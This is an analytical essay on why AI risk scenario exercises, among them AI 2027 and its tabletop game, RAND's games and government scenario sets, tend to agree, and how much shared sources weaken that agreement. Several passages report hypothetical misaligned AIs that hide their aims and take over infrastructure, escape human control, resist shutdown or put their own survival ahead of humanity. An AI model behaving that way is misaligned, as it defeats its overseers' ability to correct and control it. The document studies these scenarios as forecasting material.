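# Do independent AI risk scenario exercises converge because of evidence or shared sources?

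## What AI risk scenario exercises are and what they agree on

An AI risk scenario exercise is an organised attempt to think through how advanced AI could develop and what could go wrong. Some groups write one story about the future or several contrasting ones, some have officials act out a crisis, and some question a panel of experts over several rounds. Governments, think tanks and research groups have produced such exercises since 2018. The methods are much older. Prussian officers, for example, were playing wargames in the late eighteenth century.

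AI risk scenario exercises tend to follow a similar course. AI keeps improving, a handful of companies hold the lead, the United States and China race each other, someone hacks or steals something, and governments respond late. Agreement among a dozen groups would be substantial evidence for this picture if they had reached it separately, but it is weaker evidence if they read the same reports and invited the same people. How much weaker is not obvious.

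### Four kinds of exercise

The best-known exercise is *AI 2027*, a single narrative scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through the next few years and branches into two endings. *AI 2027* aims to make claims concrete enough that people can later check who was right, and it states that "our goal is predictive accuracy", which is unusual for such an exercise.

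A scenario set is a group of contrasting written futures published together, usually without probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, and a civil servant can ask how a draft policy would fare in each. The form comes from energy and climate planning. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its own set by cataloguing the forces that might shape AI, a step it traces to Shell's energy scenarios and the UN climate panel's pathways.

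Most scenario authors say they are not predicting anything. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each future as out of scope. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) also decline to assign probabilities in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is described as "not a prediction, but preparation across plausible futures".

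The denial that scenarios are predictions is fair for any single future, but harder to sustain for what the futures have in common. The Government Office for Science asks readers not to take the findings it draws from across its five scenarios as predictions, yet it words the first one "AI capabilities will continue to increase". Calling a future plausible, or leaving one out as implausible, is already a rough judgment of probability.

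In a tabletop exercise, or game, people act as governments, companies or other parties in an unfolding situation. One playing with one group is a run. A facilitator leads it and often decides what the players' actions cause. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a format it calls "Day After". As Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe it, participants face an acute national crisis that is also a signpost towards a world transformed by AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven, the team had done 52 runs, each using one of nine crises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work.)

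Games can be used to train people who will make decisions about AI and to explore what might happen, two purposes that are easily confused. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, wanted theirs to do both. They argue that role-play suits problems where outcomes depend on how several parties react to each other, where nobody has a good list of the available choices, and where large organisations may have to work together.

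They also cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions far better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This is decent evidence that games capture how parties respond to one another, but it doesn't extend to the technology. In a game about 2030, the AI's abilities and behavior come from the facilitator or the rulebook, and there is no real outcome yet to compare them with.

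The last kind is the structured expert survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers between rounds, and may revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk to help governments and companies decide which to deal with first. This method does produce probabilities. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The figure summarises what experts believe, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and nobody has calibrated it against events.

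### Seven claims that recur

The following claims recur across the exercises, though no single exercise makes all of them with equal force, and some include scenarios that contradict one or two of them.

1. **AI capability keeps rising to 2030.** Even the slowest British future has systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The main exception is the OECD paper, which treats a stall as plausible on information up to October 2025. That scenario has aged badly. It capped the length of software task that AI can complete at double the level of the time, about seven hours at most on the paper's own figures. By February 2026, the month the paper appeared, the figure that the Government Office for Science reports was 12 hours.

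2. **Automating AI research is what makes progress very fast.** In CFG's *The future of AI*, AI agents that take over research could compress years of advances into months. *AI 2027* puts a number on the effect: one of its fictional models triples the pace at which its developer improves its algorithms. The British authors are more divided. Automated research sets off a runaway acceleration in one of their futures and meets diminishing returns in two others, where computing power and good data run short.

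3. **Frontier development stays with a few firms.** "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose systems. The Government Office for Science expects the market for them to stay highly concentrated, and CFG warns of power gathering around those who control models, chips and data centres. Both also wrote futures in which many developers compete, so this is a claim about the likelier direction.

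4. **Rivalry between firms, and between the US and China, erodes safety.** One source is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players run governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, its developers found that firms usually end up racing, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The Delphi panel rated competitive dynamics as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, at 3.49 out of 5 for each.

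5. **The first great crisis is a cyberattack or the theft of a model.** In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence plans to steal a leading model's weights, the file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. One of CFG's endings needs no thief at all: a company publishes its weights, outsiders strip away the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

6. **Governments react late, and good outcomes need cooperation.** In that same CFG ending, policymakers shrug off the technical breakthrough and pass harmonised laws only once the damage is under way. The most benign British future depends on allies agreeing on safety standards, and it takes dangerous incidents to bring them to the table.

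7. **Misaligned AI could escape human control.** A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the most extreme British future, such a system hides its aims and ends up running critical infrastructure. RAND has a whole exercise on the theme, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report running four times. The word "could" matters here, since a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can accept the claim as easily as one who thinks it is one in two.

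### Four levels of agreement

Two exercises agree in the weakest sense when they share a framing, meaning that they ask the same questions and sort futures along the same lines. CFG arranges its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Capability and distribution are also two of the six uncertainties on which the Government Office for Science scores its scenarios. Both sets include a slow future and a runaway one, but this overlap is not evidence about which to expect. Exercises that share a framing can also overlook the same issues. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its "techno-political framing" does not focus on effects such as loneliness or the quality of jobs.

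Agreement on causal links goes further. Claim 2 is that progress becomes very fast if AI automates AI research, and claim 4 is that safety suffers if rivals race. But two forecasters could agree on a link and write almost identical scenarios while disagreeing widely about how likely the outcome is. Suppose both think full automation of AI research would have an 80% chance of bringing explosive progress. If one puts the chance of automation by 2030 at 10% and the other at 90%, their probabilities of explosive progress by this route are 8% and 72%.

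Few probabilities can be compared, because most scenario sets and games give none and the available ones often concern different events. The Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues also mention an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. These figures neither conflict with nor support each other, because the panel counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

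People can also agree on policy while agreeing on little else. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop held in spring 2025, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Hobbs and colleagues, whose range includes a stall, also want policymakers to consider all of it. People who put the chance of superintelligence at 5% and at 60% could both endorse this advice. Readers can therefore infer little about what people expect from a recommendation to prepare. They could infer more from a recommendation to spend a particular sum or halt a particular project.

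### Four explanations of agreement

The exercises may agree because several of them use the same evidence, meaning facts or measurements about the world. The clearest case is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Hobbs and colleagues extended the trend in METR's measurements to help shape their four scenarios, and the Government Office for Science lists the same data among its many sources on capability. If the measurements are sound, both groups were right to use them, but the fact that both used them does not confirm that they are sound.

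A common source, by contrast, is a document, person or group whose judgment several exercises adopt. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large international panel. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe games for senior German, Dutch and French officials that they "grounded in" the report's 2026 edition. Their co-author Stephen Clare was on the report's writing team, which Hobbs and colleagues thank for its input into the OECD scenarios. Those scenarios in turn contributed to the report, according to a note in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A judgment about which dangers deserve officials' time is harder to check than a measurement, which another laboratory can repeat, and it can pass from one document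 to the next without anyone reassessing it.

Scenario exercises may also agree because like-minded people write them. A critic in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, discusses the departure of the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, from OpenAI over safety concerns. The critic argues that leaving shows at least one serious disagreement with the company, but that Kokotajlo probably still shares most of its idea of what counts as a legitimate safety concern. The critic infers this from Kokotajlo's career, and there is some evidence against it. The reviewers thanked in the AI Futures Project's *About Us* include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods. But commenting on a draft gives a sceptic much less influence than writing it.

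The remaining explanation is exercise design. A built-in assumption is something the designers fixed before the exercise began, so it cannot be a finding. The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, which opens in April 2027, when China already has the leading American model's weights. The designers start there because they think it unlikely that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. They may be right, but no number of runs could show that theft is likely, because every run begins after it has happened. The organisers also report that "there are always cyberattacks". That could be a result of the exercise, since the players choose what to do, but they make their choices in a world where a successful theft has just taken place.

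## How much agreement is worth when sources are not independent

Suppose ten exercises each estimate the year in which AI will automate most AI research, and each estimate is typically off by five years. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too early and others too late, so averaging cancels much of the error. The average will typically be off by only about 1.6 years, which is five divided by the square root of ten. But exercises that rely on the same reports will tend to err in the same direction, and then averaging helps much less.

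The error correlation, r, is the degree to which two judges' mistakes go in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective number of sources is how many fully independent judges would carry the same information as the ones at hand. For n equally good judges whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

How much agreement is worth depends on the variance of the average judgment, which is its expected squared error. If one judge has variance v, the average of n independent judges has variance v/n. If each pair of judges has correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of judges is the size of the independent group that would have the same variance. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent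 sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a note in the same journal, still called this result surprising.

| Error correlation r | 10 exercises | 100 exercises | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

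With r at 0.5, ten exercises carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and their average is typically off by 3.7 years. Ninety more of the same kind would bring the effective number close to 2, and it could not rise above 2 however many were added. An eleventh exercise that was just as accurate, but whose errors were unrelated to the rest, would raise it from 1.8 to 2.8 if readers weighted it as a separate source instead of averaging all eleven equally.

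The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the question has a numerical answer that makes sense to average. Real exercises break all three assumptions. For example, some pairs share an author and others have no contact. The correlation r is between the judges' errors, not their conclusions. Ten good thermometers in one room will agree closely even if their small errors are unrelated, so close agreement alone doesn't show that r is high.

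Nobody has measured r for AI risk exercises, so readers have to estimate it. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments on how people estimate correlations. Training and familiarity with the subject both helped a little, and averaging the answers that one person reached by several methods could help too. A range such as 0.3 to 0.8 is still more honest than a single figure, and for ten exercises it gives an effective number between 1.2 and 2.7.

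### Five reports, or one report and four copies

Many of the claims that recur across the exercises are true-or-false claims rather than numbers, and for these Bayes' rule gives the value of agreement directly. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a group investigating it will report in its favour with probability 60% if it is true and 30% if it is false. A favourable report is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so each independent favourable report doubles the odds.

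If each report doubles the odds that a claim is true, five independent reports raise them from 1:4 to 8:1, and the reader should be 89% confident. But if four of the groups copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Only the first report then counts as evidence, so the odds rise to 2:4 and the reader should be 33% confident.

Most real cases lie between pure copying and independence. Suppose each of the four later groups is equally likely to copy the first or judge for itself. After a favourable first report, each later group has an 80% chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 65% chance if it is false. Five favourable reports then bring the reader's confidence in the claim to 53%, which is closer to the result for pure copying than to the result for independence.

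Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* uses a general formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold for combining reports that may not be independent. The formula multiplies the strengths of the separate reports as if they were independent, then corrects for how similar they are. Similarity is the probability that all the reports would appear together, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. For one report and four copies, similarity is about 7.7 if the claim is true and about 123 if it is false. The ratio between them is 1 to 16, so the correction reduces the factor of 32 to 2.

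Agreement between sources that are not strictly independent still raises the probability of a claim if each source is at least slightly more likely to favour the claim when it is true than when it is false, and if copying doesn't account for all of the agreement. Dethier thinks sources can overlap a great deal and still meet these conditions.

He finds a different weakness in arguments from agreement. They can help decide between a claim and its denial, but not between compatible claims. If ten exercises all put the automation of AI research between 2027 and 2030, their agreement favours "before 2035" over "after 2035", but it gives no reason to prefer "before 2035" to "before 2032", because every estimate fits both. Similarly, no amount of agreement that misaligned AI *could* escape human control will show whether the chance is small or large.

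### Independent of what?

The classic argument for trusting large groups is Condorcet's jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, trace it to a 1785 work by the Marquis de Condorcet and credit Laplace with the first formal proof, in 1812. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right and the jurors err independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% in a jury of 101. As the jury grows, this probability approaches 100%.

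In this theorem, "independent" means independent given the truth. Someone who already knows that the defendant is guilty must learn nothing about one juror's vote from another's. Real juries don't meet this condition, because the jurors hear the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will be wrong together. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of five, a jury of a thousand people who all weigh it sensibly will be right in about four cases out of five, and adding more jurors won't improve that.

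In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the causal network behind people's opinions, meaning who influences whom and what everyone can see. They propose asking whether opinions are independent given all their common causes, which include the evidence, opinion leaders and even trivial things like the temperature of the room. Jurors who heard the same testimony and then voted without talking to each other could meet this condition.

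This repair creates a tension between independence and competence, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) explain in *Jury Theorems*. Once the common causes are held fixed, it is no longer safe to assume that each voter is probably right. If the evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, and the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong. They use this to argue against the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

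The same reasoning applies to exercises that use METR's time horizons. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine the opinions of experts who share information. In a simple version, each group's estimate has an error from the shared data, typically two years, and a separate error from how the group interprets that data, typically one year. Squaring these gives variances of 4 and 1, so the correlation between any two groups' errors is 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging ten groups' estimates reduces the interpretation error to about four months but leaves the two-year error from the shared data unchanged, because it is the same in every estimate.

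Now suppose that the data and the interpretations were both ten times more accurate. The correlation would still be 0.8, but each group would be right to within about three months. Correlation is a ratio, so it doesn't measure accuracy, and groups that all rely on good data can be both highly correlated and correct. Having ten groups adds little to what the data already show, though a careless misreading is less likely when all ten read the same numbers in the same way.

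### Influence and selection

People in a field can come to agree through influence, when one person changes another's mind. They can also agree through selection, when the people who join the field, get funding or receive invitations already hold the view. Both make agreement weaker evidence, but in different ways.

Selection is harder to notice because everyone involved may have reasoned honestly and alone. Suppose 100 analysts study whether AI poses a serious danger. If it does, 60 of them will conclude that it does, and if it doesn't, 30 will still think so. Only the worried analysts write scenarios. A reader who then sees ten worried scenarios learns almost nothing from their agreement, since there would be enough worried analysts to write them in either case. Knowing the share of the 100 who became worried would help, but the reader never hears about the analysts who didn't.

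Organisers can limit participants' influence on each other by collecting their judgments before they talk, as the first round of a Delphi study does. This doesn't address how participants were selected, so organisers would also have to choose them from a wider list, ideally at random, and report how many declined.

Discovering that a belief spread socially removes the extra confidence that came from counting how many people hold it, but doesn't show that the belief is false. Almost everyone who believes that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old got the figure from a teacher or a book, and only a few have dated a rock themselves. In the example of the five reports, the reader's confidence falls from 89% to 33%, which is still above the initial 20%. To go below 20%, the reader would need evidence against the claim itself.

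If people who study AI closely are more worried than others, this may be a selection effect, where worried people choose to study AI, or it may be because what they learn is worrying. A survey of people's beliefs will look much the same in both cases.

### What happened when climate scientists counted their models

Climate science faced this problem earlier, with much better data. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from modelling centres around the world and compares them in successive rounds, including CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. It accepts nearly every model that follows its rules, so nobody designed the collection to be a balanced sample. For a long time, researchers usually gave each model equal weight.

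Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was, and this recovered many of the relationships between them. Models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model were all close together. In a 2013 sequel on the CMIP5 round, also titled *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti and others found that most models closely followed their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. The newer models also matched observations better than the older ones. Knutti and others wrote that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed". Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used the published literature instead of model outputs to trace the code of 167 models,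 which they sorted into 12 main families.

The effective number comes from *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010). The paper mapped the errors of 24 CMIP3 models by comparing their simulations of the late twentieth century with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and sea temperature. The error maps were strikingly similar. For winter rainfall, even the least typical model's map had a correlation of 0.52 with the average map of all 24.

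Pennell and Reichler first removed this shared pattern from each model's errors and measured how much variety was left. One of their methods gave an effective number of about 9 models and the other about 7.5. When they kept the shared pattern in, the second method gave only 3 to 4. This lower figure is more relevant to whether the models' agreement is likely to be right, because an error shared by all the models could make them agree on something false.

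Even the estimate of three to four independent models may be too high. It comes from a method that measures how many distinct error patterns the models contain. If every pair of models had the same error correlation r, the method would reduce to n / (1 + (n − 1)r²), which gives a smaller discount than the formula for averages because it squares r. Pairs of models had average error correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. With those correlations, the formula for averages would make the 24 models worth between 1.6 and 4.3 independent ones.

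Models from the same centre mattered less than one might expect. Removing six of them raised the effective number by less than 10%, which suggests that much of the similarity was common to the whole field. Pennell and Reichler estimated that one more model would add 1 to 1.5% to the total information, compared with 4.2% if it were independent. They acknowledge that they measured errors in simulating the present climate, and that skill at this may have little to do with skill at projecting trends.

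Discounting for dependence can change an estimate as well as its uncertainty. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) gave each family of similar climate models one vote, instead of one vote per model. In CMIP6, this cut 37 models to 19 votes, and the median estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet fell by 0.43 °C, to 3.44 °C, because large families happened to give high estimates. In the older CMIP5, the same rule cut 29 models to 20 votes, but the median moved by only 0.11 °C. Those models were also related to each other, but not in a way that shifted the median much.

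Labels were an unreliable guide to which family a climate model belonged to. Merrifield and colleagues found models from one centre that were quite unlike each other, and a family that included models from two separate French groups, perhaps because the groups had begun to collaborate. They also admit that their cut-off for counting models as family is subjective. Earlier versions of their method raised the worry that as models improved and converged on reality, they would be marked down as dependent because they agreed. The developers responded by using one set of climate variables to judge performance and another to judge independence. People who discount AI exercises for overlap can also mistake valid agreement for dependence, and this is harder for them to avoid because they have few observations with which to judge performance separately.

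Averaging is still useful. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, points out that the mean of all the models generally does better than any single one. Even when the effective number of models is low, averaging reduces the errors they don't have in common.

Philosophers disagree about what agreement among climate models proves. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined arguments that agreement among current models on an interesting hypothesis about future climate makes it likely to be true, should greatly raise scientists' confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that the arguments establish none of these claims. Dethier replies that this standard is too demanding. He argues that a model's support would count against a hypothesis only if the model did worse than a coin flip on such questions, which is implausible for models tested so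 thoroughly against observations. His reply works well for climate models but poorly for AI scenarios, most of which have had no comparable testing.

### Tests for a common source

Scholars who edit ancient texts work out how manuscripts are related by looking for shared mistakes. Two manuscripts that leave out the same line or contain the same nonsense word very probably descend from one faulty copy, whereas a line that is correct in both may have been copied from a good original each time. Similarly, two AI reports that misplace the decimal point in METR's figure in the same way almost certainly have a source in common, but if both give the figure correctly, we learn little about how they are related. The mistake has to be an unusual one. So many people have underestimated AI progress on their own that a shared underestimate is no sign of copying.

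Once predictions have come due, researchers can calculate r directly, much as Pennell and Reichler did for climate models. To do this, they need two groups that gave numerical answers to the same questions, and enough of those questions must have resolved. Ten questions are far too few. If two groups' errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. For ten exercises, that interval is compatible with an effective number anywhere from 1.1 to ten or more. Forecasting tournaments are better than scenarios for estimating these correlations because they ask many people the same questions.

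Citation tracing means following a claim back from report to report until it reaches an original measurement or argument. If ten reports trace back to two such origins, the claim has about two sources. But authors also pick up ideas from conversations, reviewers and former colleagues, and bibliographies don't record these influences. The link between the OECD's scenarios and the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, appears in the acknowledgments. Citations can also make reports look more dependent on a source than they are, since authors sometimes reach a conclusion first and look for references afterwards. These limits are a reason to compare the content of the documents too, as Masson and Knutti did with model outputs.

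The most direct test is to change one input and see whether the conclusion changes. Organisers could run the AI Futures Project's game without the theft of the American model and count the cyberattacks. A scenario team could give a second group of writers the same brief with a slower capability trend. If the conclusion changes, it depends on that input, and all the exercises that use the same input should count as roughly one source for that conclusion. If the conclusion does not change, it may have other support, or the authors may have been set on reaching it regardless of the data. To find out which, organisers could make a change that ought to overturn the conclusion, such as a long stall in capability for a scenario about runaway progress, and see whether the authors still reach it.

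## AI 2027 and the tabletop game built on it

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about where AI was heading. He later worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. The project credits the story with foreseeing, among other things, sweeping controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs, and concedes that it got much else wrong. That record is a fair reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on technology, but a weaker reason to trust him on how the US and Chinese governments will behave. He and his colleagues also chose which successful predictions to cite.

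Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, that he wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander compares his role on a podcast with Kokotajlo to that of a Hollywood actor who gets people to listen to an aid expert.

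The same small group has produced most of the follow-ups. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, was written by the four main *AI 2027* authors and two others. It is a proposal for what governments should do, not a prediction, according to the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The AI Futures Project also revises its forecasts every few months. In a count of the exercises that support a claim, all of this work amounts to roughly one.

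### What each step of the story rests on

*AI 2027* is a chain of causes and effects, and some steps have much firmer support than others.

| Step in the story | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Computing power, algorithms and test scores keep improving through 2026 | Measured trends, extended |
| AI speeds up progress in algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and threefold by January 2027 | The authors' estimates of the speed-up, which they later lowered for early 2025 |
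| AI automates coding in early 2027 | Kokotajlo's judgment in 2024, with a model added later |
| China steals the leading company's model | The authors' judgment of how good the company's security will be |
| AI research accelerates itself, and superintelligence arrives within about a year | The authors' model of the feedback loop |
| The AI has goals that conflict with its developer's | The authors' pick from a list of hypotheses |
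| A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down | Probably games and reviewers' comments, since none of the project's forecasts covers politics |

AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. During 2027, its fictional AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, taking ten weeks or five years.

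Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's 2027 date matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would reach the top score much later than 2026 if the trend continued. METR published its time horizon measurements in March 2025, weeks before the scenario appeared. By then the story had been set in 2027 for about a year, so the date did not come from those measurements.

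His median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and changing the dates throughout the story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland describes the accompanying timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, so someone tracing citations would credit METR with a date it had no part in choosing. METR's data did affect Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI, which moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 as he worked on the forecast.

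The AI 2027 team also obtained forecasts from an outside company, FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's account of that work, gives 2033 as the company's median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, and that of Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast, was 2028. The latest date therefore came from the forecasters least involved in the scenario. FutureSearch had added about a year to its model's estimate because governments might intervene and companies might suffer setbacks or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

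Where the story needed a specific detail, the authors had to choose one they thought unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their AI develops. The authors also tried not to pick the most likely event every month, because a future made only of likely events would be too calm. For example, a shock with a 3% chance each month has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years. This is a sensible way to write a realistic story, but if two teams both added the same dramatic event for variety, its appearance in both scenarios doesn't corroborate either one much.

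The AI 2027 team first wrote the ending in which the race continues, without aiming for a particular outcome, and then wrote the hopeful one by asking what success would look like. For a while they also tried to write a version in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months and things still go well, but they couldn't make the geopolitics believable. Both published endings include a deal between the United States and China. In the bad ending, the deal fails because both countries' AIs are misaligned, while in the good one the American AI is aligned. The endings therefore differ in whether the alignment work succeeds, which the team decided by hand, rather than in whether the two countries make a deal.

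### Who reviewed it and who played

AI 2027's introduction mentions about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, while the AI Futures Project elsewhere refers to "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers. The project thanks 79 of the reviewers by name. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

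These numbers overstate how many separate people contributed because some, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, both played the AI Futures Project's game and reviewed the website before publication. Some reviewers also worked on other exercises. Matt Chessen co-wrote RAND's Two Moonshots report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. CFG also sought informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team on CFG's own scenarios. These overlaps don't prove that anyone adopted anyone else's view. Reviewers may have objected to much of the text, and *AI 2027* doesn't trace particular scenes to particular comments or games.

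### How the game works

A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game where the other roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole AI safety field. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated.

When the game starts, the American model has been stolen, an American company has already built a superhuman coder, and research is speeding up in both countries. The AI's abilities then grow at the pace set in *AI 2027*, and the players choose how to respond. In Adler's game, a dice roll determined the AI's values, and he got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The organisers consider April 2027 the last point in their story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. *AI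 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from a Montréal AI safety group, describes a later version that begins in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

Most games end with superintelligence, which is nearly a built-in assumption because the AI keeps improving on schedule unless the players stop it. Governments' actions are less fixed. Some governments give up control to the leading company, some invade Taiwan, and in a few games the conflict becomes a world war. These outcomes could show how people react under the game's conditions, but the project reports them as happening "sometimes" or "in a few cases", which is too vague to compare with another exercise.

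Early games also informed the AI 2027 scenario, which then supplied the starting situation, pace and roles for later games. If the scenario and the games both feature a late government reaction, that agreement is therefore little more than one piece of evidence.

### Two games with opposite winners

The organisers sometimes change the assumptions, and Thomas Kwa took part in two such variants. In one, a US government far more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other, where China's government had those qualities and the rest of the players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would.

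Kwa attributes this to China having little to offer. The United States started with far more computing power and more influence abroad, so China gained by accepting an American proposal to pause, while the United States could refuse a Chinese one and keep racing. Even Brazil wouldn't back the Chinese plan, for fear of opposing the United States. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

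If this explanation is right, the winner depended on which government took the danger seriously and how much computing power each side had, both of which the organisers had fixed. The split of computing power has a good basis in reality, but the governments' attitudes are a guess about future leaders. A standard game also makes such a guess when it casts both governments as less worried, so its bad endings can't be independent evidence that governments will fail. The reversal does count in the game's favour in one respect, since a game that ended the same way whatever the players were like would be useless for studying governments.

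But these were only two games, and they differed in more than the choice of government. The AI player drew new goals, and the facilitator had new moves to rule on. If the choice of government made no difference and humans won half of all games, a human win in the first variant and an AI win in the second would still happen a quarter of the time. If the choice mattered a great deal, so that humans won 90% of games with a worried United States and 10% with a worried China, the same pair of results would happen 81% of the time. That makes the results about three times as likely if the choice matters this much, which is some evidence but far from decisive. Four games of each variant would be much better. If humans won four of those eight games and the choice made no difference, all four wins would fall in the same variant only about 3% of the time.

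Animal advocates changed the story more. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a game about how AI might affect farming and their campaigns. The organisers had played the *AI 2027* game unchanged once, rewritten it for an earlier event, and then revised it again for Warsaw. The Warsaw scenario began in January 2029, with China rolling out an AI system for raising chickens in China and Africa. The game still ended with the United States and China close to a world war and animal welfare sidelined. The organisers saw the same drift towards conflict in every run.

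This conclusion seems to hold with new players and a new plot, but the rules came directly from the *AI 2027* game, and Lifland and a colleague had helped develop or run it. The organisers also had AGI arrive after the second of four rounds. They later suggested making players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race, which implies that the format itself pulled players towards the race.

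The AI Futures Project published another variation in January 2026, this time as a written story. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld gave the leading American company two rivals, each only a month behind, and had the misaligned AI resist being shut down. China still steals an American model, a whistleblower still goes to the *New York Times*, and by November 2027 a merger and a presidential order have again consolidated most of the companies' computing power. These repeated events can't be treated as robust results, because Lifland and Kokotajlo helped shape the story and it keeps the original dates. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so readers can't tell which change caused which effect.

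### The criticism of the timeline model

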